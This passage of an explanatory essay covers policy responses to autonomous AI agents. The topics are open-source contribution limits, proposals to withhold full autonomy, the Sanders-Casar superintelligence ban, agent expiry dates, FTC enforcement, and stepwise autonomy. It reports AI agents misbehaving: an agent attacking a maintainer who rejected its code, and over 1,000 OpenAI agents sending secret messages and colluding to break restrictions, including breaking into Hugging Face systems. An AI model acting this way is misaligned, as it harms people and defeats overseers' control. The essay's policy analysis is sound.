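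Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply, and he thinks he was unusually well prepared because he already understood OpenClaw and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. SunPy's *AI Usage* policy forbids contributors from using AI in a way that shifts disproportionate effort onto the project, but enforcing that rule also takes effort.

Some open-source projects have decided that restricting outside contributions is less work than continuing to accept them. The maintainers of PocketBase, a database program, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI spam. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that in 2026 GitHub gave all maintainers a setting that does the same, and the team behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Chiang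 argues that such limits reduce the number of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. Two of the worst recent attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, spread through accounts that projects already trusted.

Some projects refuse outside pull requests, partly because AI usually generates them, but have their own agents write the code instead. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes tldraw and Flue as examples. Their maintainers know who runs those agents and can correct them.

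These norms therefore constrain owners who use their real names and want to stay welcome, but have little effect on an anonymous owner with a spare account. Communities protect themselves by restricting everyone they don't know. This hurts beginners most, because they have no reputation yet and need the small tasks that matplotlib was reserving for them.

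## Should deployment wait for rules?

If neither law nor custom can yet hold an agent's anonymous owner to account, one response is to keep such agents out of use until something can. Some people would withhold the most autonomous agents altogether. Others would release agents with built-in limits, enforce existing law until a gap appears, or increase autonomy gradually as evidence comes in.

### Withholding full autonomy

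Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up more control. All four worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

They rank AI systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest of five levels, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. The model chooses between paths at the second level, picks tools at the third, and decides whether to continue at the fourth. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

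Their argument depends on that last step, where an agent can write its own code and open security holes nobody foresaw. Below it, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues assessed 14 values and found that risk rises with autonomy for nine of them, including privacy and security. For the other five, such as efficiency, benefits rise too. These are judgements based on research and product marketing, not measurements. They found "no clear benefit" to full autonomy.

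Taken literally, the top level includes ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code, which writes and runs code. But the paper's fuller definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that runs its code inside a sandbox it can't escape would be acceptable. On that reading, the paper's objection applies more to OpenClaw's default settings than to agents themselves.

A harder objection is that people are poor supervisors. In Anthropic's trial, they caught far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did, so insisting on human approval could make an agent less safe. Mitchell and colleagues can reply that they want reliable override systems and clear boundaries, neither of which requires a person to approve every step. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the error by comparing separate warning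 systems, which is very different from approving one request after another.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites the July incident, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It also accuses OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic of racing ahead despite promising to halt or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards.

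Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

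The pause applies to development, so agents that already run on released models could presumably keep running. The greater threat to them is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the abilities to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six listed characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

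An OpenClaw agent can edit the files that contain its own instructions, so a prosecutor could argue that it modifies its own functions. Because the bill uses the word "possess", the crime would extend to an owner who keeps the agent on a home computer. A defence lawyer could answer that the bill defines these traits as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that an edit such as adding a note about dinner guests could not do so.

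Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. The sponsors say that today's models can automate AI research, which is one of the forbidden traits, so the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It would also punish reckless violations, not just intentional ones. Sanders answers that some harms are too large to wait for. According to Roll Call, he compared them to the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic. The sponsors get some support from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

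Other critics expect foreign companies to build whatever American ones may not. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

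Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). By November, Casar was proposing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only AI that repeatedly designs better AI, so it would barely affect an agent that sorts email.

### Agents with an expiry date

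Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, proposed in 2024 that agents carry labels and wind down after a set time or number of actions. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes him describing agency as a set of "dials" that run from 0 to 11. A time limit turns down only one of these dials.

Internet engineers solved a similar problem decades ago, when they found a way to keep misdirected packets of data from circulating forever. Each packet carries a counter that every router on its path reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero.

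An agent that reached its limit would stop unless its owner renewed it, so forgotten agents would stop. At present, an agent keeps running if its owner does nothing.

A limit like this is little use against fast mistakes. Within two hours of submitting code, MJ Rathbun attacked the maintainer who had rejected it. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example if an agent has cancelled one hotel booking and not yet made the next. Winding down could avoid this by letting the agent finish what it has started but take on nothing new.

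The more serious problem is that anyone who runs OpenClaw can delete the counter from the code, so Zittrain's idea works better if the services that agents use enforce it too. An email provider can refuse an expired credential whatever the harness does, though this won't help if the owner has given the agent an ordinary password.

Whether time limits are worth the trouble depends on how many agents people have forgotten, and nobody has counted them. Google and Meta could count those in their own products by checking how many active agents belong to customers who haven't opened the app for a month.

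### Enforcing the law and waiting for a gap

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks early rules are likely to be wrong. The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur* quotes his warning that by the time heavy-handed regulators understand a technology, "it will have changed". The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes the agency as "a cop on the beat for our markets". At the same hearing in April, Ferguson disclaimed any role as a general AI regulator. He added that an earlier planned rule on AI and algorithmic pricing would have imposed "staggering" compliance costs, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*.

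Ferguson does not oppose all new laws. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, report his view that lawmakers writing rules for companion chatbots need empirical evidence, because anecdotes and high-profile incidents dominate the debate. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, he would rather wait for evidence, even if that means acting late.

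But evidence about agents may not emerge by itself, because many of their harms go unnoticed. The agency that is supposed to notice them had only two of its five commissioners in April, according to Tech Policy Press.

The best reply is that the FTC can collect the evidence itself. It can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything, as it did with chatbot companies in September 2025. It could order Meta and Google to provide figures on their agents' failures. Such studies take time, as the chatbot report was still unpublished in June 2026, and this one would reveal little about self-hosted agents. Still, a regulator that is collecting data has a much better case for waiting than one that relies on news reports.

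### Widening autonomy in steps

The World Economic Forum recommends expanding safeguards along with an agent's powers. An organisation would match the agent's autonomy to the setting, the risks and the organisation's own experience. It would keep human approval for tasks with serious consequences and would not give one agent access to every critical system. The caterer in Leeds might let the agent draft orders for a month, then place small ones, and only later pay larger bills.

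Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want to involve regulators through pilots and regulatory sandboxes. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. They also want legal protection for companies that disclose incidents early, and national observatories to pool test results and incident data. They write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer deployment delays, but give no figures.

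Small pilots are bad at detecting rare harms. Suppose that 100 agents run for 30 days, each waking 48 times a day, and none does anything seriously harmful in those 144,000 wakes. If the wakes are independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below about one in 48,000 wakes (3 ÷ 144,000, a standard approximation). A million agents would wake 48 million times a day, so they could still cause up to about 1,000 serious harms a day at that rate. The same result from 10,000 agents would lower that limit to about ten a day. This is a good reason to increase numbers gradually.

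Success at one step may also be weak evidence of success at the next. Claudius's shop largely stopped losing money in Anthropic's office, but not in a newsroom. And organisations can give agents more autonomy without looking at any evidence, as some financial firms have done. A stepwise scheme needs someone to decide in advance which results would justify more autonomy and which would justify moving the agent back a step.

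### Which harms can anyone undo?

The safety of deploying agents before rules exist depends partly on whether the damage they cause can be repaired. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollbacks", tools that void or undo what an agent has done. A rollback could cancel an order for 200 bags of almond flour, but if the agent had also sent the wholesaler a guest list, the rollback couldn't erase what the wholesaler had learned from it.

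Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible supports Ferguson and the Forum, because it suggests that most mistakes can be corrected. It does not address Sanders and Casar's fear of a single disaster, which an overall rate would not reveal. The figure supports different rules for different actions better than it supports the same rules for all agents. For instance, an agent could edit a draft freely but need stronger checks before publishing it.

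### Can anyone restrain open-source agents?

How well limits on OpenClaw agents could be enforced depends largely on what share of them rent their models, and nobody has published that figure. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse to serve an agent that had no expiry date. But if the agent ran an open model at home, a ban on possession would stop it only if the police found it.

Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that hobbyists can't train the most advanced models at home. A government can inspect the few companies that train them, but once one of those companies publishes an open model, nobody can recall the copies. This is a reason to decide on safeguards for such models before their release, even if everything else can wait. The argument is weaker for the harness, because OpenClaw's code is already public.

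### Who gains from early rules, and who pays for delay?

Large companies can afford lawyers and audits, so a charter system could protect them from smaller rivals. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, the technologist Raffi Krikorian contrasts AI that people control with AI they lease from a handful of companies. He wants to widen access to powerful tools instead of closing it down for security.

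But large companies can entrench themselves without new rules. Lawfare describes how Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and how Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as the search firm Glean from using data from Slack, which Salesforce owns. A rule's effect on competition depends on what it requires. A charter may cost more than small developers can afford, while an expiry date costs almost nothing to build. A right of access like the one in Senator Warner's bill would help newcomers.

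Users also lose something when deployment is delayed. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Those are mainly reasons not to pause the models. Most people would lose less by waiting for a personal agent, since agents still fail more than half of ShellBench's everyday tasks, but the loss varies a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that could help a blind person navigate busy staircases, and that person would lose far more from a delay than someone who wants a restaurant booking.

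Muse reached the UK 11 weeks after the United States, once the Competition and Markets Authority had secured fairer terms. Comparing complaints and refunds in the two countries could show what British users gained from the wait, though differences between the two groups of customers would make the result harder to interpret.

### What would change people's minds

| Answer | Finding that should move its supporters | Finding that should move its critics |
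|---|---|---|
| Withhold full autonomy | A reliable way to verify that agents cannot override their limits | Agents that run their own code cause far more harm than the same models doing the same jobs within enforced limits |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | The most capable models consistently stay within their instructions and accept shutdown, even under attack | A near-disaster that existing controls failed to stop, or a foreign commitment to pause that inspectors can verify |
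| Give agents an expiry date | Forgotten agents cause few complaints | Services trace much of their unwanted traffic to agents whose owners have been absent for weeks |
| Enforce existing law first | Repeated injuries for which no court or regulator can hold anyone responsible | Victims win compensation quickly, including from people who host their own agents |
| Widen autonomy in steps | Agents that did well in pilots cause serious harm soon after gaining more power | Pilots accurately predict how often agents fail at the next step |

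Within months, Meta and Google could test the claims about expiry dates and granting autonomy in steps, because they control their customers' agents and hold the records. They could give randomly chosen groups of customers different time limits or spending powers and publish the results. No one can run the same experiment on OpenClaw's users, although services could compare complaints about agents with and without expiring credentials.
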